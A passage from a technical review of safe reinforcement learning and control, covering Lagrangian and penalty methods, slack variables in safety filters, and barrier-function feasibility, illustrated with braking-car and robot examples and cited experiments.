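With a multiplier λ on the peak cost, the Lagrangian is always largest at p = 0, where it equals 80 − 0.1·λ, or at p = 1, where it equals 4 + 0.4·λ. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 152, where both equal 64.8. The gap is therefore about 39.

The example compares only policies that use the same p at every step. An agent with memory could randomize once at the start, stopping immediately with probability 0.2 and otherwise continuing forever. Its expected peak cost would be 0.4 and its expected return 0.2·4 + 0.8·80 = 64.8, which closes the gap. Memory gives no such advantage when the constraint is on expected total cost, because for any policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure. Many learned controllers choose actions from the current state alone, so the gap remains for them.

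A limit on the expected peak is still a limit on an average. At p = 0.2, 80 percent of trajectories reach a cost of 0.5, above the limit of 0.4. If every trajectory had to stay below the limit, the agent would have to stop immediately, for a return of 4.

The result casts doubt on methods that handle peak costs with multipliers, such as *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which learns a separate multiplier for each state. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead propose a single objective that reduces the peak cost while it is too high and otherwise raises the reward. They also tested a standard Lagrangian policy on a cart that balances a pole, and it exceeded its peak-cost limit when they varied gravity at random after training.

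### How sensitive the weights are

The most extensive measurements come from Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and found that the best value depended strongly on the task. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with two rules that adjust λ automatically. One is the gradient rule described above. The other is a PID rule, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a classical controller. It makes λ respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated one, in order to dampen oscillations. For the four navigation tasks with a budget of 10, the average costs near the end of training were:

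| Task | Best fixed λ | Gradient rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| Button | 11.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Push | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |

The gradient rule met this budget on all four tasks. With a budget of 25, it went slightly over on three tasks, while the PID rule met the budget on three. Across both budgets, 11 of the 24 average costs exceeded the budget. Spoor and colleagues used the same PID settings for every task, so tuning them separately might have improved that rule's results.

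Lagrangian methods have particular trouble with a budget of zero, which allows no violations, as a hard constraint would. Costs are never negative, so no policy can stay strictly below zero. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the multiplier can never decrease. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that Lagrangian methods failed to reach a reasonable reward when the budget was zero instead of the customary 25. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports that training was unstable at zero and that results differed greatly between multiplier step sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

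Fixed penalties have a similar problem of scale. In the grid world of *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), a smaller cost for falling into a hole required a larger weight to produce similar behaviour. But *CSPO* (2026) explains that a very large weight can make the training updates noisier and the policy overcautious.

*MC-CPO* (2026), a study of tutoring software, however, varied the penalty weight from 0.05 to 5 in its larger experiments and found no sensitivity to it. But behaviour can be unsafe even when it is insensitive to the weight. The delivery robot, for example, takes the fast route at every weight from 0 to 39.

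### An early comparison on a power grid

In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) used simulation to compare a soft penalty with a policy built on an invariant set. They trained controllers for a small grid with three generators, three loads and three controllable sources such as batteries. The generators' rotor angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of their normal values while the loads varied at random.

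For the first controller, Tabas and Zhang computed a set of states in which a linear controller can keep the grid despite any disturbance within known bounds. They built the policy so that the neural network could choose only actions that keep the grid in this set. They trained the second controller with the same learning algorithm, but with a penalty proportional to the total constraint violation, whose weight they tuned by hand.

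Training lasted 200 episodes of 100 steps, about 17 minutes of simulated time. The first controller never exceeded the limit. The second exceeded it early in training and then learned to stay within it. In a later test, both controllers started from the same state and faced the same new disturbances, and only the second exceeded the limit.

The test result comes from a single example with one penalty weight, so it doesn't show how often penalties fail. The first controller also had the advantage of a linear model and known bounds on the disturbances. The experiment does show that a policy can satisfy a constraint by the end of training without learning to satisfy it in general.

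### When soft constraints are the better choice

The grid controller's guarantee depended on information that designers often lack. Guerrier and colleagues observe that hard guarantees largely depend on a known or learned model of the system. Kushwaha and Biron's review says the main obstacle to scaling up certificates is high-dimensional and partially observable systems. A soft method needs only a cost signal. If a simulator can detect a collision, an algorithm can penalise it, however many state variables the robot has. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adding a multiplier to a standard algorithm requires relatively small changes to the code.

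Many requirements are also matters of degree. Passengers dislike hard braking, but a car that never brakes hard is not safer. Motor wear, energy use and the can-collecting robot's flat battery are similar, because an occasional violation does some harm but the system recovers. A budget such as "at most two hard stops per hour" expresses the requirement directly, whereas a hard constraint would give up performance to prevent events the owner is willing to accept.

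Soft constraints can also rank actions when no safe action is left. When the car is 6 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, no action satisfies the one-step condition, but a penalty on impact speed still ranks full braking highest.

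## When a penalty does the work of a hard constraint

The delivery robot stops crashing once the penalty exceeds 40, even though the fast route is still allowed. Massiani and colleagues prove that deterministic systems have such a threshold. The main condition is that a system that has left the viability kernel always fails within some fixed number of steps T_f. There is then a finite penalty p* above which every optimal policy is safe. Each of these policies also performs as well on the original task as any safe policy can.

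### The threshold penalty

In the theorem, the learner collects its usual reward, pays p once if it reaches the failure set, and collects nothing afterwards. The value of a state is the highest return, net of the penalty, that any policy can obtain from it. The proof compares *viable* states, which lie in the kernel, with doomed ones, and shows that a large enough p makes leaving the kernel a bad choice everywhere:

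1. An action that leaves the kernel earns at most R_out on that step and puts the system in a doomed state.
2. From there, the system collects at most R_d per step for at most T_f + 1 steps, and it pays the penalty at step T_f at the latest. The doomed state is therefore worth at most R_d·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) − p·γ^(T_f).
3. An action that stays in the kernel earns at least R_in, and the next state is worth at least V_min, the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy.

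Staying is better whenever R_in + γ·V_min exceeds R_out plus γ times the bound in step 2. Solving for p gives p > p*, where

p* = [R_d·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^(T_f).

A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its penalised return equals its ordinary return. When p exceeds p*, only safe policies can be optimal, and the best of them is the one with the highest ordinary return. Any further increase in p lowers the values of states from which failure is unavoidable and changes nothing inside the kernel.

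Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the lowest viable value is 0. Then R_d and R_out are at most 1 and R_in is at least 0. With T_f = 100 and γ = 0.99, the bracket equals 63.76 + 1.01 = 64.77, and dividing by 0.99^100 = 0.366 gives p* ≈ 177. With γ = 0.9, the bracket falls to 11.11, but dividing by 0.9^100 ≈ 0.0000266 gives p* ≈ 418,000.

| Longest time to failure T_f | p* at γ = 0.99 | p* at γ = 0.9 |
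|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 12.7 | 22.9 |
| 100 steps | 177 | about 418,000 |
| 200 steps | 655 | about 16 billion |

The exponential growth comes from the delay between the mistake and the penalty. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 418,000 that is 100 steps away is discounted to only 11.1, just enough to cancel the most the learner could gain by leaving the kernel. Each additional step of delay multiplies the discounted penalty by γ again.

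The car needs a much smaller penalty because it cannot postpone a crash for long. If its speed never exceeds 10 m/s, a doomed car hits the wall within 20 steps even under full braking. The formula then gives p* ≈ 24.5 at γ = 0.99, which is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Suppose the reward for each step is the distance covered in metres. When the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it earns a total of about 10 whether it stops or crashes, so a penalty of 1 is enough to make braking the better choice.

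In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, the formula gives the smallest penalty that works. A robot on a shelf loses reward at a rate of 1 per second until it reaches the far end, and gains reward at the same rate while falling off the ledge. Crossing the shelf takes 5 seconds and the fall takes 1 second. The smallest penalty that works is about 4,400 with a time horizon τ of 0.1 seconds, and 4.4 with τ = 1 second. For very long horizons it rises again towards 6, because the reward lost on the way across then counts in full, so a longer horizon can require a larger penalty.

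### Lowering the threshold

The task reward also affects how large the penalty must be. Massiani and colleagues computed optimal policies for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When they rewarded only rest at the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded every state near the target position, at any speed, some states from which failure was unavoidable became attractive, and the threshold rose to 111. A third reward, which was reduced for high speed and for thrust, made some viable states unattractive and required a penalty of 136.

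Penalising the mistake earlier also helps. If training ends the episode as soon as the car leaves the kernel, T_f becomes 0 and the threshold falls to about 2.0 at γ = 0.99 and about 2.1 at γ = 0.9. But the designer then has to know where the kernel ends, and could use that knowledge to build a hard constraint.

### What the theorem requires

The assumption that T_f is bounded fails even for the pendulum from the first section, whose motor can hold it still at up to about 0.15 radians. If the pendulum starts at rest 0.001 radians beyond that angle, with the motor pushing back at full torque, it takes about 1.8 seconds to reach the limit of 0.3 radians. Every tenfold reduction in the excess adds another 0.7 seconds, so the time to failure has no upper bound. For any finite p, there are therefore doomed states where the discounted penalty is negligible, and the proof no longer works.

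Massiani and colleagues argue that an unbounded T_f is often a defect of smooth models rather than of machines. A standard model of walking predicts that some unavoidable falls take infinitely many steps, which does not match experience with robots or people. A bounded T_f is therefore plausible for many machines, but this argument does not give the designer a value for the bound. The designer usually doesn't know V_min or the kernel either, so the formula is more useful for understanding what determines the penalty than for calculating it.

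The theorem also describes only optimal policies. A learner can fail during training whatever the penalty, and a nearly optimal policy can be unsafe. Suppose a policy behaves optimally for 1,000 steps and then crashes. With discount factor γ = 0.99, penalty p = 1,000 and rewards of at most 1, the crash reduces the return from the starting state by less than 0.05. Returns can be as high as 100, so the loss would not be visible on a training curve.

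Very large penalties also disturb training. A neural network then has to represent task rewards of order 1 and penalties of order 100,000 with the same function. It also shares its parameters between viable and doomed states, so an error in one region can alter the values in the other. Massiani and colleagues describe it as an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a network approximates the values. This question matters for the zero budgets of the previous section, where the Lagrange multiplier can only rise. Under the theorem's assumptions, a rising multiplier does no harm because every value above p* yields the same safe behaviour, but the network still has to learn from ever larger penalties.

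Experience with small penalties is mixed. Kushwaha and Biron trained policies with a penalty weight of 1 and measured how often they broke a safety limit:

| Simulated task | Steps in violation, no penalty | Steps in violation, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 23.0% | 21.8% |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 35.0% | 18.3% |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 77.8% | 13.1% |
| Running robot with a speed limit | 97.9% | 97.8% |

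The experiments did not include larger weights, so the results don't show whether the penalty was too small or training fell short of the optimum.

Finally, the proof assumes deterministic dynamics. When failure is random, the required penalty also depends on its probability. The delivery robot's threshold, for example, would be 4,000 if its crash risk were 0.05 percent instead of 5 percent.

### Why a small allowed risk breaks the equivalence

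Massiani and colleagues show that a looser requirement can be harder to enforce with a penalty than a strict one. Their example has one viable state and one failure state. The agent can stay where it is, for no reward, or take an action that leads to failure but earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.1, choosing the second action with probability θ gives an expected discounted reward of 0.1·θ and a discounted risk of 0.1·θ. If the allowed risk is 0.01, the best policy has θ = 0.1.

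The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so the penalised objective is

0.1·θ·(1 − 0.1·p).

For p below 10, the agent maximises this by always failing, and for p above 10 by never failing. At p = 10 the objective is zero for every θ. The right policy is among the optimal ones, but so is the policy that fails with certainty, and the penalised problem gives no reason to prefer either. (The calculation treats the choice as one made once. If the agent chooses again at every step, the allowed θ drops to about 0.09, and the tie at p = 10 remains.)

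The duality gap is zero in this example, as it was for the delivery robot at its threshold of 40. The difference is that a zero-risk requirement applies to each trajectory separately. It amounts to deleting the actions that leave the kernel, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a deterministic solution. A positive risk allowance generally requires a particular mixture of safe and unsafe actions, which a fixed penalty cannot determine.

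### Policies that are random by design

Many learning algorithms, including the widely used soft actor-critic, reward randomness. They maximise the expected return plus a temperature α times the discounted sum of the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over its actions. The optimal policy then gives every action a positive probability, including actions that leave the kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* concludes that no finite penalty reproduces the hard constraint exactly in this setting.

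The paper proves an approximate version for systems with finitely many states and actions. A policy is δ-safe if, in every viable state, it assigns probability at most δ to each action that leaves the kernel. For any δ above zero, the optimal policy is δ-safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value, and a large enough penalty brings its action probabilities as close as desired to those of the constrained optimum.

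With one safe and one unsafe action, the policy picks the unsafe one with probability

1/(1 + e^(Δ/α)),

where Δ is the difference between the values of the two actions. To push this probability down to 0.001, Δ must be at least 6.9·α. A higher temperature therefore calls for a higher penalty, and in the paper's grid-world experiments a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty.

Small tolerances add up over a long run, just as small crash rates do. With δ = 0.001, a system that faces such a choice at each of 1,000 steps may have a 63 percent chance of leaving the kernel. Always taking the policy's most probable action after training removes the randomness, and the resulting policy is safe if δ is small enough.

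Training with entropy can even make this final policy more robust. In one experiment, the reward rose as a pendulum leaned closer to 40 degrees, an angle at which its motor could not hold it, and falling past 90 degrees brought a penalty of 90. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright, where more actions were safe. They withstood more random disturbance of the motor but earned less reward. A simulated hopping robot showed the same pattern, and at high temperatures some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

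### Slack variables in hard constraints

Engineers also soften constraints that began as hard. When no action satisfies all the constraints of a safety filter or predictive controller, its solver cannot find a solution. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) lists disturbances, model errors and state estimation errors as common causes. The designer must therefore either provide a second controller to take over or soften the constraints.

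A slack variable lets a constraint give way by a chosen amount. The designer replaces each constraint g_i(x, u) ≤ 0 with g_i(x, u) ≤ ξ_i, where ξ_i ≥ 0 is the slack, and adds its price to the original objective J:

minimise J + w₁·Σξ_i + w₂·Σξ_i².

Some constraints should not have slack. A motor cannot exceed its maximum torque, so *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds slack only to the learned barrier conditions and keeps the input limits hard.

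The linear term can make the penalty *exact*. If the problem is convex and w₁ is large enough, the softened problem has the same solution as the hard one and uses slack only when the hard one has no solution. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) covers this property. The threshold for w₁ is the largest Lagrange multiplier of the hard problem, which measures how much the objective would improve per unit of loosening. Above that threshold, loosening a constraint adds more to the penalty than it takes off the objective.

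Take the earlier case of the car's filter with κ = 0.2, at 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, while the policy outputs +3 m/s². The hard filter's multiplier is about 60 per metre of margin, so any w₁ above 60 gives the same action as the hard filter:

| Price of slack | Acceleration | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 60 or more, w₂ = 0 | −3.0 m/s² | 0 |
| w₁ = 30, w₂ = 0 | −0.1 m/s² | 0.59 m |
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 100 | −1.8 m/s² | 0.24 m |
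| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 10,000 | −3.0 m/s² | 0.003 m |

With w₁ = 30, the car practically coasts all the way to the wall and hits it at about 9.9 m/s, because under a linear penalty each additional unit of violation adds the same amount. A quadratic term penalizes large violations more strongly but adds almost nothing for the first millimetre of slack. A purely quadratic penalty therefore always leaves some violation when the constraint is binding, even if an action that satisfies the constraint exists. Designers usually combine the two terms for this reason, as Schoellig and colleagues explain.

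The multiplier varies with the state. At 10 m/s, a w₁ of about 82 is enough at every distance from which the car can still satisfy the condition. At 1 m/s, the required w₁ is about 1,070, because braking then has much less effect on the margin. A designer therefore needs a bound on the multiplier over all the states the machine may visit. Simply choosing a huge value can be detrimental, as *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* illustrates with an example of a large linear term.

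### What slack does to the guarantee

An exact penalty preserves the proof of forward invariance. If h is valid, the system starts in S and w₁ is large enough, the filter finds a suitable action without slack at every step, just as the hard filter would. If an unexpected disturbance pushes the system out of S, the softened filter still returns an action. This penalty has an advantage over the one in the safe value function theorem, because a reliable solver finds the optimum of a small convex problem at each step, whereas training may never find the optimal policy.

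When the filter does use slack, the one-step condition weakens to

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(x(k)) − ξ(k).

If the slack never exceeds ξ_max, applying this inequality at each step shows that a system starting in S keeps its margin above −ξ_max/κ. With κ = 0.2 and at most 0.1 m of slack, the margin can fall to −0.5 m. A designer could add a buffer to allow for this, but would first have to prove the limit on the slack, which the penalty in the objective does not guarantee. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that slack ensures the program has a solution but does not ensure that the resulting action is safe.

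When the car is 6 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, even full braking falls 0.8 m short of the condition. With a large w₁, the softened filter brakes fully and records 0.8 m of slack at each step until the car hits the wall, and the solver returns a success status each time.

Slack can also replace a correction that the filter was supposed to make. Kushwaha and Biron's filter uses a purely quadratic slack penalty with a weight of 10,000. In their quadrotor task, a unit change in the action changes the predicted margin by only about 0.0022. With these numbers, slack covers about 91 percent of any shortfall, and the change in the action covers the rest. The quadrotor still violated its altitude limit on only 0.4 percent of steps, but this is an experimental result and does not follow from the invariance proof.

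A low intervention rate does not show that a policy has learned to be safe. In the two-legged walker experiment with κ = 0.5, the filter changed the policy's action on only 6.2 percent of steps, but the walker broke its speed limit on 84.5 percent, compared with 77.8 percent without a filter. At most steps, no action within the actuator limits could meet the filter's condition, so slack relaxed it. This result comes from a single training run, but across three runs with κ = 0.9 the walker still broke the limit on 37.0 percent of steps. A Lagrangian method with no filter reduced the figure to 3.3 percent.

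Kushwaha and Biron therefore recommend reporting how often the filter uses slack, and how much, separately from the violation rate. In *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a supervisor uses the size of the slack as a signal for shifting the balance between performance and safety while the vehicle is driving.

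## Why a safe next step can lead to an unavoidable failure

A hard filter protects a machine only if every state of S has a suitable action that the machine can produce. Proving this takes work, and a weaker test is much easier to program. The next-step check asks only whether the next state is permitted. Put the car 6 m from the wall at 10 m/s again, and let it brake fully from the start:

| Step | Distance to the wall | Speed | Is the next state permitted? | d − v²/10 |
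|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.000 m | 10.0 m/s | yes | −4 m |
| 1 | 5.025 m | 9.5 m/s | yes | −4 m |
| 2 | 4.100 m | 9.0 m/s | yes | −4 m |
| 3 | 3.225 m | 8.5 m/s | yes | −4 m |
| 4 | 2.400 m | 8.0 m/s | yes | −4 m |
| 5 | 1.625 m | 7.5 m/s | yes | −4 m |
| 6 | 0.900 m | 7.0 m/s | yes | −4 m |
| 7 | 0.225 m | 6.5 m/s | no | −4 m |

The check passes seven times before the crash at 6.3 m/s, although the margin in the last column was negative from the beginning.

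The next-step check also hardly depends on the action. At 10 m/s, switching from full acceleration to full braking changes the car's next position by only 4 cm. The check therefore allows every action until the car is about 1.015 m from the wall, and below 0.975 m it allows none. A policy that coasts from 6 m passes the check at every step until the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) point out in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that a controller confined to permitted states would have to predict an unknown length of time ahead to guarantee safety. How far ahead it must look depends on distance and also on factors that Derajić (2026) lists in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*: the robot's dynamics, its actuator limits, the range of its sensors and the motion of the obstacles. In *FAITH*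 (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, the learner maximises reward subject to safety in states from which safety is still possible, and minimises the worst harm along the trajectory in all others.

### Distance and stopping distance

Using the distance as a barrier function doesn't solve the problem. With h = d and κ = 0.2, the next distance must be at least 80 percent of the current one. Under full braking from 6 m, the car meets this condition for two steps. It is then 4.1 m from the wall and moving at 9 m/s, where the condition requires a next distance of 3.28 m but full braking leaves only 3.225 m. The condition fails five steps earlier than the next-step check, but a collision was already unavoidable before the first step. No other κ makes h = d valid, because when a car touches the wall with any forward speed, d is zero and no action can keep it from becoming negative.

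The margin from the earlier sections, h = d − v²/(2a), where a is the strongest braking available, excludes the states from which a collision is unavoidable. Derajić uses a general version of this subtraction. The reachability value of a state is never larger than its distance to the obstacle, so it equals that distance minus a nonnegative correction for the dynamics. For the car, the correction is the stopping distance.

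The brakes must be able to deliver the deceleration a. If the designer enters 8 m/s² for brakes that reach only 5 m/s², the function d − v²/16 classifies the car as safe at 6.25 m and 10 m/s, although it needs 10 m to stop. Kim warns against the extreme case of treating the action as unlimited. The condition can then appear satisfiable while the controller commands forces that the machine cannot produce.

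Limits on how fast an actuator can move also matter. Suppose the car is accelerating at 3 m/s² when the controller calls for full braking, and its acceleration can change by at most 2 m/s² per step. The car then passes through +1, −1 and −3 m/s² before it reaches −5, and from 10 m/s it needs 12.4 m to stop. For this car, d − v²/10 is only a candidate, because the state must also include the current brake setting.

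### Assuming the controller that the proof needs

A designer can also overlook the problem by assuming that a safe policy exists. Kim illustrates this mistake with a short theorem: if some policy keeps the system in a set for all time, from every starting state in the set, then the set is forward invariant under that policy. This is true by definition and doesn't provide a controller. Kim applies the assumption to a vehicle that touches a wall while moving toward it at the speed of light, with its acceleration limited to 1 m/s². Under the assumption, the vehicle counts as safe because its position is permitted, but no available action can keep it out of the wall for even an instant.

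According to Kim, the same circular reasoning appears in modern work on barrier functions. The standard theorem begins "if h is a control barrier function", and this condition already assumes that a suitable action exists at every state. Choosing a candidate from geometry and then citing the theorem therefore assumes what needed to be proved. Kim gives a schematic example of a paper that states its theory for machines in general and builds a filter using the squared distance to an obstacle as its certificate, but runs its experiments on a robot with commanded speed, which can always stop at once. Kim doesn't name or count papers that make this error, so the tutorial doesn't show how common it is.

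Naming one suitable action for each state is enough to remove this circularity. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (Dokania and Nakka, 2026) does this for a simulated wheeled robot that steers and accelerates near a round obstacle. Its h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, v²/(2a). The proof is a recovery rule in which the robot brakes as hard as possible and leaves the turning rate alone. Under this rule h never falls, even if the robot is heading straight for the obstacle.

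A paper can also explicitly assume feasibility instead of proving it. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) combines a safety constraint with a constraint that drives the system to a target, and its theorem assumes that the resulting program is feasible. The paper names the action limits as one cause of infeasibility. The buffers it adds for unknown parameters increase the action that the constraints require, most of all at the start. The theorem is not circular, but anyone who applies it still has to check that the program is feasible.

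### When the action affects the constraint late

Distance is a bad certificate for the car because the action affects it only through the speed. In continuous time, the distance changes at the rate −v, which does not depend on the acceleration u. A condition on the rate of change of h = d therefore holds for every u or for none, so it places no limit on the action. The *relative degree* of h is the number of times it must be differentiated before the action appears, which is 2 for the distance.

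High-order barrier functions repeat the barrier construction until the action appears. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) gives the usual recipe, which adds to the rate of change of h a function of h itself. With linear functions, the car's second margin is

h₂ = c₁·d − v,

and the filter requires that h₂ fall no faster than the rate c₂·h₂. The constants c₁ and c₂ are called gains. Working out the derivative gives a limit on the acceleration:

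u ≤ c₁·c₂·d − (c₁ + c₂)·v.

If the system starts with both d ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 and the filter can always meet this limit, both margins stay nonnegative. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds only on the intersection of the sets, so starting at a permitted distance is not enough.

The construction ignores how hard the car can brake. Where h₂ = 0, the filter requires u ≤ −c₁·v, so the car must brake at c₁·v or harder. For speeds up to 10 m/s and braking up to 5 m/s², c₁ can be at most 0.5. With c₁ = 0.5, the protected set is d ≥ 2·v, which keeps the car at least 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s and 10 m away at 5 m/s. These distances are two and four times the car's stopping distance at those speeds. With c₁ = 1, the set includes the car at 10 m and 10 m/s, where full braking would still prevent a collision but the filter requires 10 m/s². With c₁ =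 2, the set includes states from which a collision is unavoidable.

The gain c₁ thus determines which states the set contains, while c₂ only determines how quickly the system may approach the set's boundary. A nonlinear first step that replaces c₁·d with √(2a·d) makes the set exactly the viability kernel, although the slope of this function is infinite at the wall.

*Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the relative degree identifies the derivative where the action can enter, but whether an available action is strong enough must be analyzed case by case. The same difficulty arises in discrete time when an action affects h only after several steps. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) reviews the corresponding chain of auxiliary functions. If a machine has several limits that respond after different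 numbers of steps, the designer must build a chain for each one.

### Kim's obstacle experiments

Kim tested in simulation how much the choice of certificate matters. In each trial, a robot with a radius of 0.25 m had to reach a goal in a 10 m by 10 m square with ten randomly placed round obstacles, each with a radius of 0.4 m. Each setting had 100 trials with varying starts and goals. The controller ran in steps of 0.01 s and enforced either a barrier condition or a short look-ahead check, with the same objective in both cases.

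Two of the simulated systems had no inertia, a point robot with commanded speed and a three-link arm with commanded joint speeds. For these the check looked one step ahead. Neither system collided in any trial, with either the check or a barrier filter at any gain from 1 to 5. In the third system, the action was an acceleration of at most 5 m/s², the same as the car's braking limit. Its check looked two steps ahead, and its barrier filter used a high-order condition with equal gains. The table shows the percentage of trials with a collision:

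| Controller | Top speed 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step check | 87 | 91 | 93 | 90 | 88 |
| Barrier filter, gains of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier filter, gains of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier filter, gains of 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| Barrier filter, gains of 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| Barrier filter, gains of 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

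The two-step check covers 0.02 s. Stopping takes 0.2 s from 1 m/s and 1 s from 5 m/s, so the check reacts too late even at the lowest speed. High gains cause a similar problem in the barrier filter, because they let the robot approach an obstacle too fast for its limited acceleration.

Infeasible programs were a poor warning of collisions. Kim recorded none with the two-step check, although about nine in ten trials with that check ended in a collision. With barrier gains of 5 and a top speed of 3 m/s, 82 percent of the trials had a collision and 2 percent had an infeasible program.

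The zeros in the table do not show that low gains are valid because, as Kim says, a collision proves a tuning invalid but the absence of collisions proves nothing. A robot with a true collision rate of 2 percent still has a 13 percent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. In the wall calculation, for example, with gains of 2 and a speed of 5 m/s, the protected set includes a car 2.5 m from the wall, where the filter would require braking of 10 m/s². The calculation does not carry over exactly to ten round obstacles in a plane. By that calculation, gains of 4 would also be valid at 1 m/s, where 17 percent of Kim's trials had a collision.

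An invalid certificate can still work flawlessly with one particular policy. Massiani and colleagues prove that for a filter that picks the nearest allowed action to produce the best safe policy, its constraint must, at every state of the kernel, allow the safe action nearest to the policy's choice and exclude every unsafe action that is as near or nearer. Other errors in the constraint do no harm. For example, a policy might always begin to brake 30 m from the wall, slowing from 10 m/s at 1.7 m/s². This policy never proposes a dangerous action, so even the next-step check would appear to protect the car. After retraining, the policy might brake later, and the same check would let the car crash.

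### Recursive feasibility

Kim says that published work on controllers that plan ahead often neglects recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if a plan exists now, another will exist at the next step.

Checking more steps ahead helps, but whether any fixed number of steps is enough depends on the machine. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 m to stop, yet a check that looks for a plan of five permitted states in a row can still pass 4.4 m from the wall. A ten-state check can pass at 7.5 m, and a twenty-state check always fails below 10 m. If a limiter keeps the speed at or below 10 m/s, a car that can no longer avoid the wall hits it within 20 steps whatever it does. A plan of 20 permitted states therefore proves that the car is still in the kernel, and the check is recursively feasible. No fixed length is enough for the pendulum from the earlier sections, because its time to failure has no upper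 bound.

A terminal set, as in the predictive safety filter described earlier, removes the need to know this length. Dokania and Nakka use the set where h ≥ 0 as the terminal set and require only that the other planned states stay clear of the obstacle. A first plan must still exist, and the proof assumes perfectly known dynamics and a fully measured state.

Another way to protect feasibility is to add a second barrier function that keeps the system where the condition on the first has a solution. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the second barrier must also be feasible, which may require a third, and so on. The chain sometimes ends, as it does in the paper's example. There, the first barrier requires the action to have a positive effect on its margin, and the second keeps that effect above a small constant. The action affects the second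 margin equally strongly in every state, so no third barrier is necessary. But the example puts no limits on the action. With limits, there could be states where no allowed action satisfies the condition on the second barrier.

### Conflicting constraints

An exact test can show whether several constraints conflict. They conflict if, for example, avoiding the wall ahead requires the car to accelerate at −4 m/s² or less, and avoiding a vehicle close behind requires −2 m/s² or more.

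*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) uses such a test for two constraints that are linear in the action, based on a form of Farkas' lemma. Write the constraints as p₁·u ≥ r₁ and p₂·u ≥ r₂. Some u satisfies both if and only if

λ₁·r₁ + λ₂·r₂ ≤ 0 for all λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 with λ₁·p₁ + λ₂·p₂ = 0.

For the car, the constraints are −u ≥ 4 and u ≥ −2. Adding them with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 gives 0 ≥ 2, so no acceleration satisfies both. If u has several components and no limits, two constraints with nonzero vectors p₁ and p₂ can conflict only when the vectors point in exactly opposite directions. A robot that can steer as well as brake therefore has fewer conflicts than the car. Action limits add constraints of the same form and bring back some of the conflicts.

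With slack, the solver would return an action for the car, but the danger would remain. In Kim's later simulations of robots in crowds, collisions still occurred even with a barrier filter, and Kim offers competing constraints as one explanation.

### Deciding feasibility exactly

For restricted classes of problems, recent methods can determine exactly whether a suitable action exists. The easiest case is a single linear constraint p·u ≥ r at one state, with separate limits on each actuator. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, set each actuator to whichever of its limits raises p·u most. If p·u is still below r, no suitable action exists; otherwise, one does. When the policy's action respects the actuator limits, their algorithm finds the suitable action nearest to it in at most n passes for n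 actuators. Each pass fixes the actuators that have reached a limit and spreads the remaining correction over the others. The test also shows whether a solver failed because the actuators are too limited or because of a numerical error. As they note, it does not establish that a suitable action will exist at later times. For the next-step check in the opening table, an exact test at each state would correctly find a suitable action seven times in a row.

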